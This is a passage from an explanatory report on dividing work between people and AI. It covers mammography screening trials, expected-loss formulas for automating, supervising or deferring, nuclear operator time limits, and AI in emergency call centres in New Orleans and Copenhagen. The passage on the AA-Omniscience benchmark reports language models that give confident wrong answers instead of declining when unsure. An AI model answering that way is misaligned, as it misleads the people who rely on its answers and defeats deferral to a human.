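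The trial also did not test complementarity, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. It compared people with AI to people without it, and the meta-analyses usually find a gain in that comparison too. Still, the trial's gain came in real patients, with far less human work and no increase in false alarms.

#### Why this design can succeed

This design depends less on people recognising the AI's errors than one in which the AI gives a verdict on every case and a person must decide each time whether to believe it. In the Swedish trial, before any radiologist looked at a mammogram, the AI's risk score determined how many would read it. A wrongly high score led to an unnecessary second reading, while a wrongly low one removed the second reading but still left one radiologist to examine the mammogram.

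Cancer is rare in screening, and second readings of low-risk mammograms find few cases, so the programme could drop many of those readings and miss few additional cancers. This would not work if the AI ranked patients badly, or if dangerous cases were spread evenly across the risk scores.

The AI's marks on the image were also fairly easy to check, because a radiologist can judge the marked spot directly, which takes less work than checking a complete diagnosis. Sánchez thinks this may explain why AI has helped doctors detect cancers and bowel growths but did not help them with open-ended diagnosis. No trial has tested that explanation. The Swedish trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from that of the risk scores, because the same women received both.

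Radiologists and AI also tend to miss different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* applied an AI to 249,402 past screenings in southern Denmark. The AI was set to raise as many false alarms as the first radiologist to read each scan. It flagged 117 cancers that were diagnosed only after a normal screening result, compared with 39 for the first radiologists. But it flagged fewer of the cancers that the screening programme had found, 1,156 compared with 1,252. The second comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because they had helped to find those cancers.

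Automation bias remains possible in the Swedish design because the single reader of a low-risk mammogram may read less carefully. A stricter design hides the AI's result until people have given their opinions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a threshold, the case went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This design performed better than conventional reading and kept the AI from influencing the first two opinions, but two radiologists still had to read every mammogram.

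A human reader may eventually add little to AI breast cancer screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI alone found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests instead of 5.5%. A trial would need an AI-only group to test whether people can reject the extra false alarms without also dismissing the extra cancers.

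An emergency service could adopt the Swedish approach by having AI choose which calls a second person listens to. Every caller would still reach a call-taker, who would not need to accept the AI's assessment for the second person to join. A trial in Copenhagen instead tested showing cardiac arrest alerts to the original call-taker, who has to judge whether each alert is right. However, a second listener would have to join during the call, whereas a mammogram can be read later.

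### When the checker is overloaded

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if that person has time to think about them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) examines this problem in cyber defence, where AI systems flag unusual activity and write out their reasoning for a human analyst. The explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them. The usual solution is to send the analyst only the riskiest cases, but this assumes the analyst can always give those cases the same attention.

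In one example, a submarine technician monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices alongside other duties. Alerts about serious intrusions appear in the same list as alerts about outdated printer software, and some never clear. The technician learns to ignore most of them, which is reasonable until there is a real attack.

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has manoeuvred in the past hour. For each alert, the software would then handle it automatically, show the technician the single riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or send it to experts on shore if communications allow. As the workload rose, the software would handle more of the low-value alerts itself. Because it would estimate the danger of an attack separately, it would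 bring more alerts to the technician's attention when a communications link was open, even at a busy time.

This gives the AI more authority when the technician is least able to notice its mistakes. Conklin and colleagues recognise that it could encourage complacency, so they propose recording every alert the software handles and requiring the technician to review a sample regularly.

The system has not been tested with operators, and its thresholds need calibration. The central claim, that conditions on board predict how well a person reviews the AI's work, is still a hypothesis. Staff in an emergency call centre can also lack time for review during a storm, when doubtful calls pile up and nobody is free to listen to them again. A service could measure how workload affects review by planting known errors in the AI's advice during simulated shifts and comparing how many the staff catch in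 quiet and busy periods.

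## How can the stopping point be calculated?

An emergency service that plants known errors in its software's advice can measure how often its staff catch them. With that figure and a few others, it can estimate whether people should do a task themselves, supervise a machine doing it, or leave the machine to work alone. The calculation is easy, but good numbers for it are often hard to get.

### Person or machine

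Suppose the task is to sort calls into urgent and non-urgent ones. An error costs L on average. A person makes one with probability h, and also adds a cost c in working time and delay. The person's expected loss, which is the average cost per call over many calls, is therefore hL + c. The machine's running costs are small enough to ignore, but it gets call x wrong with probability q(x), so its expected loss is q(x)L. The machine has the lower loss when

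q(x) < h + c/L.

Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 units, a person errs on 5% of calls, and the person's time and delay add a loss of 10 units per call. The units can be money or any other measure, as long as all losses use the same one. The threshold for handing a call to the person is then a machine error rate of 0.05 + 10/1,000, or 6%. A machine that errs on 5.5% of calls is slightly less accurate than the person but still the better choice, because the time it saves outweighs its extra errors.

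This allowance for time shrinks as errors become more serious. If the loss from an error is 100,000 units, the threshold is 5.01%, and saving staff time barely justifies accepting a less accurate machine. Avoiding delay can still justify it. For a patient in cardiac arrest, c includes the harm from each minute of waiting and may be large.

### Adding a supervisor

A service can also let the machine act while a person watches. If monitoring costs m per call and the supervisor catches an error in time with probability r, the expected loss is

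q(x)(1 − r)L + m.

The table uses the earlier figures and a monitoring cost of 6 units to compare a machine that errs on 8% of calls with one that errs on 2%. Without supervision, the expected loss per call is 80 units for the first machine and 20 for the second. It is 60 for a person working alone.

| Errors the supervisor catches | Weaker machine, supervised | Best choice | Better machine, supervised | Best choice |
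|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | Supervise | 8 | Supervise |
| 60% | 38 | Supervise | 14 | Supervise |
| 20% | 70 | Person alone | 22 | Machine alone |

Supervision is clearly best while the supervisor catches most errors. But operators who are out of the loop lose awareness and catch fewer, and in some experiments they cope worse with failures when the machine does more. This loss of awareness can be a reason for less automation or for more, depending on the machine. With the weaker machine, the service should return the calls to people once the catch rate drops below about 33%, but with the better machine it should remove the supervisor once the rate falls below 30%.

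A more accurate machine can make a supervised operation worse. Suppose the service replaces the weaker machine with the better one, and the supervisor pays less attention because errors now occur only once in fifty calls. If the supervisor's catch rate falls from 90% to 20%, the expected loss rises from 14 to 22. Removing the supervisor would lower it only to 20. The new machine reduces the expected loss only if the supervisor catches more than 60% of its errors.

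Break-even rates like these are useful because a service rarely knows r exactly but may still be able to tell whether its staff are well above or well below the break-even rate.

The formula assumes that supervisors never add errors, but in practice they sometimes overrule a machine that was right. If they do this on 1% of the calls that the better machine gets right, and each mistake costs 1,000 units, supervision costs another 9.8 units a call. At a catch rate of 60%, the total is then 23.8 units a call, so the machine does better alone. The clinical studies of AI advice led to a similar condition, that overrides have to correct more errors than they introduce. Here, the net savings from overrides also have to cover the cost of monitoring.

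Engineers can sometimes design a system to prevent the supervisor's errors. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that operators should be able to start a safety system but not to cancel one that is working correctly. This suits a reactor because shutting it down is usually the safe choice. Ambulance dispatchers have no equivalent safe choice, because an ambulance they send to one caller is unavailable to the next.

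The formula also treats h as fixed. People who return to manual work after years of supervising may make more errors than they used to, so returning may become a worse option the longer a service goes without manual work.

### Misses and false alarms

A single value of L hides the difference between missing an emergency and raising a false alarm. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, separate the two in a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It needs the rates at which each of them misses failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability p that there is a failure to detect. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected loss for either is

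p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an automatic detector misses 1% of pump failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the checks where the pump is fine. A person misses 20% of failures but raises false alarms on only 1% of those checks. If the pump has failed in one check out of 1,000, the detector is better only if a miss is more than about 210 times as harmful as a false alarm. If failures are ten times as common, that threshold drops to about 21 times. To choose between the person and the detector, a designer therefore needs to know how common failures are and how harmful each kind of error is, as well as the error rates.

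### Passing hard cases to a person

The machine's chance of error varies from call to call, so the service can automate the calls below the threshold and pass the rest to a person, which is called deferral. C. K. Chow derived the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. A machine with Chow's "reject option" declines to classify a case when its probability of error is higher than the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. Here, a person decides each declined call, at a cost of hL + c. Dividing that by L, the cost of an error, gives h + c/L, the same threshold as before.

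A mediocre machine can be useful if it defers hard calls to a person. Suppose that 80 of every 100 calls are easy and 20 are hard, and that the weaker machine errs on 1% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones, which gives its overall error rate of 8%. If the machine handles the easy calls, at an average loss of 10 units each, and a person handles the hard ones, at 60 each, the average loss per call is 20 units. It would be 80 for the machine alone and 60 for a person alone. Having a person supervise the machine would do better than deferral only if the person caught more than 82.5% of its errors.

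However, this assumes that the person is still right 95% of the time on the hard calls. If all the person's mistakes fall on those 20 calls, the person gets a quarter of those calls wrong. The average loss then returns to 60, which is no better than having the person take every call.

Newer methods, known as learning to defer, also train the system on records of people's decisions. The system estimates how likely the person is to be wrong on each case, and hands over only the cases where the person is likely to do better than the system. The service needs enough records of its own staff's decisions, and the estimates go out of date when the staff or their working conditions change.

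#### Does the machine know when it is unsure?

Deferral works only if the machine's estimated chance of error is higher for hard cases than for easy ones. If the weaker machine estimates a 1% chance of error on every call, the service will automate them all, at an average loss of 80. If it estimates 8% on every call, which is its true average, the service will pass them all to a person.

The service also needs calibrated probabilities to compare q(x) with a threshold. When the machine gives calls a 10% chance of error, it should be wrong on about 10% of them. Ranking calls by risk is enough if the number of staff is fixed, because a service that can review one call in ten only has to know which tenth is the riskiest. The Nanning model ranked patients well but gave poor probabilities, so it would suit a service with fixed staff better than one that uses a threshold.

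Language models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields that include health, law and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which include those it answered partially or not at all. In late 2026 the rate was 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

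Knowing more does not make a model more cautious. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest guessing rates, at 8%.

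A cautious model can be more useful for deferral than a more knowledgeable one. For example, one model might answer 75% of cases correctly and guess on 59% of the rest, while another answers only 60% correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest. A person takes every case that the model declines. Using the earlier figures, the average loss is about 154 units with the first model and 39 with the second. A person handling every case alone would average 60, a smaller loss than with the first model.

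These guessing rates come from factual questions, so they do not measure whether a model would flag a caller's account as too vague to judge. A service would have to measure that on its own calls. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Decision Index, which is slightly more relevant. It includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, and a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. If a model fails that test, a service should not trust it when it reports high confidence.

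### When a person has no time

If nobody could diagnose the problem and act before the deadline, h is close to 1 and r is close to 0, so almost any working machine is better than a person. Nuclear engineers use this as a test, requiring an action to be automatic if the plant needs it sooner than operators can reliably diagnose the fault and respond.

The original edition of the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set minimum times that designers had to allow before their safety analysis could count on an operator to act. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the times from the 1994 edition, which draw on simulator measurements. In the table, n is the number of separate control movements the action requires.

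| Expected frequency of the event | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

Operators get more time for rarer events, which they have had less chance to practise. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate, validate and track these times.

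British practice is simpler and stricter. ONR expects that no human action will be needed for about 30 minutes after operators learn that the plant needs a safety system. Operators must then be able to finish the action before the last moment at which the plant can still reach a safe state. If that moment comes 25 minutes after the alarm, ONR's rule requires the action to be automatic. Under the 1994 American times, an operator could do it if it took one movement and the event was expected once every 50 years, since at least 14 minutes are required. For an event expected once every 500 years, the minimum is 26 minutes, so the operator could not. The International Atomic Energy Agency also suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room, and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

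ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule reflects a belief that people are most likely to err just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR therefore accepts that a crane driver might respond sooner. The driver is already in control, few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop.

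A generous time limit can also reduce the safety margin on paper. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant designer, discuss a break in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system. Safety analyses for several Korean plants assume that operators take 30 minutes to respond, while the US regulator accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants are based. Assuming a longer leak makes the calculated accident worse. Lee and colleagues therefore favour the shorter times, but add that someone must first verify that they suit the Korean plants.

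On a runway, the best division of authority can change within seconds. Inagaki (2003) analyses an engine failure during take-off in *Adaptive Automation*. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it and begin stopping the aircraft, and the alert may be false.

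Inagaki compared expected losses and showed that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would save the pilot a step. But in experiments, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

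### Other goals and formal methods

The best level of automation also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. Inagaki describes a simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 of the ten-level scale in the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube. The expected time to complete the steps was shortest at level 6, where the machine acts unless the operator objects. Mental workload was lowest at level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the operator.

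Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design, can provide a guarantee instead of an average. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) applies them to systems that people and automation control together, using driving as the example. The method starts with a detailed computer simulation of human thinking. An algorithm queries the simulation repeatedly to build a simpler model of the driver with a limited number of states.

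Hajnorouzi and colleagues then treat driving as a game in which the automation makes some moves and the modelled driver and surroundings make the rest. The automation has a winning strategy if it can avoid every unsafe state whatever the driver and surroundings do. If software finds no such strategy, the designers either refine the model of the driver or let the automation do more, such as braking in an emergency as well as giving warnings. A designer could use this method to look for the lowest level of automation that can guarantee safety.

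The guarantee covers only what the modelled driver can do, and a real driver may do something else. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose checking each strategy against the full simulation and correcting the driver model when the strategy fails. They have tried the method on a simplified driving scenario but have not yet applied the correction step.

### Where the calculation fails

The most serious errors are often too rare to count. If a machine handles n cases without an error, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails in fewer than one emergency in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 emergencies without a mistake. Simulators can supply some of these emergencies, but only the kinds that somebody has thought of.

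The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, once estimated that criteria for operator actions could prevent 3.8 core melts in every 10 million reactor-years, or about one every 2.6 million reactor-years. An estimate like this can help a regulator compare proposals, but nobody can check it against experience.

Multiplying q by 1 − r also assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to catch every error. But a single fault can make both the machine and the supervisor fail, as the loss of airspeed data did on Air France 447. Suppose a machine errs on 2% of cases and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors. Then 0.2% of cases go wrong. If one error in ten comes from a fault that also prevents the supervisor from noticing it, and the supervisor catches 90% of the others, 0.38% of cases go wrong, almost twice as many. A service that plants errors to measure r would miss this problem unless it sometimes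 corrupted the supervisor's information too.

Copies of the same software can also fail together. A hundred misjudged calls count the same in the formula whether they happen over a year or in one night, but a hundred in one night could leave a city without ambulances.

Expected loss is a poor guide when a loss would be permanent. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 9 million units has an expected loss of 9, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 10. An organisation that could recover from the smaller loss but not the larger one might reasonably choose the option with the higher expected loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. A regulator could, for example, set a maximum probability of disaster and compare costs only among the designs that meet it. An ambulance service could let software send an ambulance, which a dispatcher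 can recall, but require a person to approve any refusal.

Somebody also has to choose L, and technical knowledge alone can't determine it. Software that recommends where to send the last free ambulance has a built-in judgement about whose risk matters more, and the dispatcher may disagree. In the model from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a person who works with a much better detector mostly relies on it and has little responsibility for the result. But if the automation's settings put different values on the outcomes than the person does, the person relies on it less, even when it is better at detection. If the software's designer chose L, the calculation could count such a person's overrides as errors.

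Some values do not fit into L. A patient may want a human to make a decision about them, and a fall of one percentage point in the machine's error rate doesn't weaken that wish. The law may also require a human decision, regardless of the result of the calculation. In these cases, the service can still use the calculation to find out how much error and delay the human decision adds.

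## What does AI do in emergency call centres today?

Most emergency call centres have started by using AI for tasks where mistakes do little harm, which require less proof that the AI is reliable. It transcribes and translates what callers say, and answers calls that are not emergencies. A few services have gone further. New Orleans lets AI answer some calls to 911, the US emergency number, and Copenhagen has tested software designed to detect cardiac arrests during calls.

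### From answer to dispatch

According to *DispatchMAS*, the US national curriculum for dispatchers divides a call into six phases. The table adds the time before a person answers, because AI now handles some calls alone at that stage.

| Phase | What AI does in some centres | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Before a person answers | Handles non-emergency calls, filters repeat reports of a crash, calls back people who hung up | Takes all other calls |
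| Intake | Transcribes and translates the caller's words | Establishes the location and the problem |
| Assessment | Warns of a possible cardiac arrest or suggests a priority | Questions the caller and decides the priority |
| Dispatch | Drafts a summary of the call | Chooses the responders and sends them |
| Updates | Extends the transcript as the caller speaks | Notices what has changed and tells the crew |
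| Instructions | Translates them | Talks the caller through, for example, chest compressions |
| Closure | Helps to write the record | Decides when to end the call |

Suggesting a priority has the most direct effect on patients, and EU law classes software that does it as high-risk.

AI translation often supplements human interpreters instead of replacing them. New Orleans began with a one-way service that translated and transcribed what the caller said, according to Route Fifty's *AI-driven 911 translation saves first responders time, money* (2023). Staff use it in the first moments of a call, while they wait for an interpreter. Newer products translate in both directions, and CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, lists them among the main uses of AI in call centres.

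Automatic transcripts of emergency calls can be poor. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which the best of three speech-recognition models had a word error rate of 42%, which means 42 wrong, missing or added words for every 100 spoken. In another study, on simulated French calls, a general-purpose model had a word error rate of 36%, and one the researchers had trained on such calls had a rate of 16%. Newer models may do better, but mistakes in a transcript can carry over into any summary that software writes from it.

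AI can save call-takers the most work on non-emergency calls, which the same centres usually answer. In April 2024, AI in Monterey County, California, received 9,635 calls and handled 2,920 of them (30%) without a call-taker, according to *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the US telecommunications agency, NTIA. Its 2025 review, *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations*, reports that the number of calls reaching a person fell by an average of 36% there and by up to 40% at Jeffcom, a centre in Colorado. These figures don't show whether callers got what they needed, and a caller who gave up might be counted the same way as one who was helped.

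#### How many centres use it?

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The article appeared in December on EMS1, a trade news site owned by Lexipol Media Group, and the figure is based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. It includes centres that are only comparing products, so the share with AI in live use is probably well below 42%. Several respondents may work at the same centre, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

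The respondents thought AI should start with transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers, but their prediction about their own jobs isn't evidence of what the technology can do.

Staff shortages explain much of the interest in AI. In a 2025 survey of 1,379 call-centre staff and managers, 74% reported open positions and 58% had difficulty hiring, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. NENA, the 911 professionals' association, organised the survey with Carbyne, which sells software to these centres, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). Carbyne stands to gain from the shortage, but the shortage is severe in New Orleans, where Carbyne supplied the AI.

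### The crash rule in New Orleans

Each car accident in New Orleans brings 20 or more 911 calls, according to Karl Fasold, the city's 911 director, in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Those calls used to join the same queue as all other calls, so someone reporting a heart attack could wait behind several drivers reporting the same collision. Fasold estimates that the service is about 40% understaffed, according to GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*.

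Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, sets out the rule that the service adopted. AI answers a 911 call only if three conditions hold:

- someone has already reported a vehicle crash, and the centre has notified responders;
- all the call-takers are busy;
- the new call comes from within 200 metres of that crash.

The AI asks whether the caller is reporting the accident at that location. If the caller gives any reply except "yes", in any language, the call goes back to the queue for a person. If the caller says "yes", the AI tells them that the centre knows about the accident and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information. Otherwise, they may hang up. The centre keeps a recording.

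Accounts differ on the second condition. GovTech says the AI immediately takes every call near a live crash, and does not mention busy call-takers. Fasold includes the condition in his statement, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* (OPCD is the Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the service). He had also described it in the NTIA fact sheet, whose latest figures date from April 2024, so he did not invent it in response to the 2026 criticism.

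They also differ on when the district started using the AI. GovTech says 2023, and *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First* (OPCD, 2023) announced in June of that year that the district would be the first to use the tool. But in August 2026 Fasold said the district had used it for two years. Mondaq's *AI Triaging Tools Used In 911 Calls* (2024) shows that it was running by August 2024. The district may have begun using the tool the year after announcing it, but then GovTech's date would be wrong.

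#### Bourbon Street

Early on 1 January 2025, a man drove a truck into the New Year crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. GovTech reports that AI answered the first two 911 calls and then routed them to a person. For roughly 20 seconds, the service recorded the attack as a hit-and-run crash.

This seems to conflict with the rule that the AI only takes calls near a crash somebody has already reported, since the first call about a new incident should then reach a person. GovTech does not explain the discrepancy, but an unrelated crash may already have been reported nearby, or the system may have worked differently at the time.

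It is also unclear whether the AI caused the wrong label, because people made a similar mistake. Bill Salmeron, the head of the city's ambulance service, recalls in an Axon blog post (2025) that a supervisor first told him about "a truck that hit a few people". Trucks hit pedestrians in accidents far more often than in attacks, so a hit-and-run was a reasonable first guess. Both calls reached a person, and there is no evidence that the 20 seconds delayed the response.

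The rule has three strengths. It relies on the caller, who is at the scene, to answer a simple question, instead of relying on software to judge an emergency from a description. It uses the dispatch computer's list of live crashes, which no call-taker could remember. And when the answer is unclear, a person handles the call.

Its main weakness is that it relies on the first report being right. If the attack had stayed on record as a crash for ten minutes, the AI would have asked later callers whether they were reporting the accident on Bourbon Street, and many could truthfully have said yes. It invites people with more information to stay on the line, but a caller can't know that the centre has misunderstood what happened. Repeat calls are usually redundant, but they are also how a centre finds out that its first report was wrong. A call-taker who heard three people in a row describe an attack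 would soon correct the record.

A caller who says "no" may also have to wait. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* says such callers go straight back to a human dispatcher, but the AI only answers when every call-taker is busy. They therefore return to the queue, where they would have been without the AI.

Fasold estimates that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day. If a repeat call takes a minute, that is about 120 calls a day in a centre that handles more than a thousand. To measure the downside, the district could listen to a sample of its recordings and count the callers who said "yes" but needed help or had new information.

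#### A false headline and silent software

In August 2026 the Shreveport Times, a Louisiana newspaper, published a story headlined "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human". The headline was false and contradicted the story itself, Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), which reported that the AI would only direct emergency calls to a human dispatcher. Axios reported that the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, and that worried residents rang the city council and the mayor's office. The Shreveport Times's parent company changed the headline on 10 August, and the paper apologised, according to *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (OPCD, 2026).

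Fasold told Axios that the district would not let AI handle real emergencies, because "someone could die" if it made a mistake. This limit is less clear than it sounds, because a person or an AI has to question the caller before anyone knows whether a 911 call is a real emergency.

The district had done little to prevent such a rumour. GovTech reports that the district does not explicitly tell callers when they are speaking to AI, although the voice is obviously not human. Seattle's fire department was more secretive, using AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A 2019 memo had warned of bias based on accent, disability and race. FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) reports that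 the department had not addressed that warning when it began using AI on live calls in 2023, and that experts want it to stop until it has published an evaluation.

An announcement at the start of each call would delay a frightened caller by a few seconds. A service can avoid this delay by publishing its rule and its error rates in advance. Publishing them would also let outsiders check for the bias described in the Seattle memo.

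### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A caller can keep a patient in cardiac arrest alive by pressing on the chest, but often starts only when the dispatcher recognises the arrest and explains what to do. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise an arrest. Their model analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019 and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. It processed 169,049 calls, three-quarters of the total, but could not process the rest because the servers were too small and sometimes went down.

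The model detected more arrests than the medical dispatchers did, but raised many more false alarms.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly ruled out (specificity) | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The last row looks bad mainly because arrests are rare. Of every 100,000 calls, about 660 concerned an arrest, and the model caught roughly 560 of them. It also raised about 2,580 false alarms, on 2.6% of the other 99,340 calls.

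When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer assigned the call at random to one of two groups. In one group, an alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. In the other group, the system recorded when the alert would have appeared but didn't show it. Most of the 5,242 calls were false alarms. The researchers excluded these and some others, such as calls where someone had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

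Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they received the model's alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, even though the model's alert came about 20 seconds earlier on average. Dispatchers who received alerts were also no more likely to give instructions for resuscitation.

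The alerts had little room to improve recognition in the trial. It included only cardiac arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers evidently found those easier to recognise too, since they recognised 90.5% of them unaided but only 77.5% of all arrests. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the alerts' effect from two points worse to seven points better, so they may have helped a little.

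Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt an alert that was wrong more than four times in five. But following every alert might still have been the better policy. It would have identified 54 more arrests across both groups and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulance runs for each additional arrest, which seems reasonable on a quiet day but could be too many when ambulances are scarce. The trial can't show whether the policy would have been better, because its main comparison left out the false alarms and it did not measure harm to patients who waited longer.

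Blomberg and colleagues suggest more training for dispatchers and a more specific model. Another option, similar to the Swedish screening trial, is to alert a second listener, so that acting on the alert does not depend on first convincing the dispatcher.

### How much has anyone tested?

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They found 18, only two of which were randomised trials. In eleven of the studies, researchers built a model and tested it on past records, but they didn't test it on independent data from elsewhere or assess whether its probabilities were accurate. Lee and colleagues left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so they may have missed some tests.

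The second trial had a more encouraging result than Copenhagen's. When there were too few ambulances, its software estimated lower-priority patients' risk to help dispatchers decide who should get an ambulance first. Dispatchers prioritised correctly 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. Still, ranking patients who are already waiting is a promising use, because the software does not have to raise an alarm and the number of ambulances stays the same.

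In one study of cardiac arrest software after its introduction, the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. Dispatchers are likely to struggle with the same calls, so they may be a weaker backup for the software than one would expect from their separate error rates.

#### Language models and urgency

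Two of the 18 studies used large language models as their main model, and both relied on simulated calls or written scenarios. The largest related test took place in a hospital emergency department in Thessaloniki, Greece. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the records of 39,375 patients who had come to the department. Each record contained the patient's age and symptoms, and usually vital signs such as heart rate. Each model rated urgency on a five-level scale, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of the 25 doctors who had seen the patients.

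They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek v3.1, which is only moderate agreement.

All seven models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors had, but they were not consistently cautious. GPT-5 Instant predicted hospital admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors had admitted. Qwen 3 predicted it for about 79% of them, but also for about 43% of the patients whom the doctors had not admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model at choosing a department, but did badly at identifying patients for the shock room, which treats the most critically ill.

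The study did not follow the patients to see who was right, so a disagreement with the doctors was not necessarily a mistake by the model. It also used one fixed prompt and models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best models could do now. They are an even poorer guide to how models would perform on emergency calls, where nobody has measured the patient's heart rate and the model would depend on what the caller managed to say.

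Between 2% and 10% of each model's answers were unusable, for instance because they named a department that did not exist. The same problem could occur with emergency calls. Nedos and colleagues could exclude those cases from the analysis, but a dispatch service would need a person ready to take them.

### London, 1992

None of these live systems chooses which ambulance to send. The London Ambulance Service automated that choice on 26 October 1992 and had to abandon the automated system the next day. The *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993) gives the official findings.

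Under the old system, call-takers wrote the details on paper forms and put them on a conveyor belt. A colleague collected the forms, picked out repeat calls and passed each one to the allocator for that part of London, who chose an ambulance. The new software was supposed to automate most of this. It tracked the ambulances by radio, and crews pressed buttons in the vehicle to report events such as reaching a patient.

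The software needed almost perfect information about every ambulance's location and status, but radio messages failed to arrive, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned. The software then sent two ambulances to one patient, or sent one that was not the nearest.

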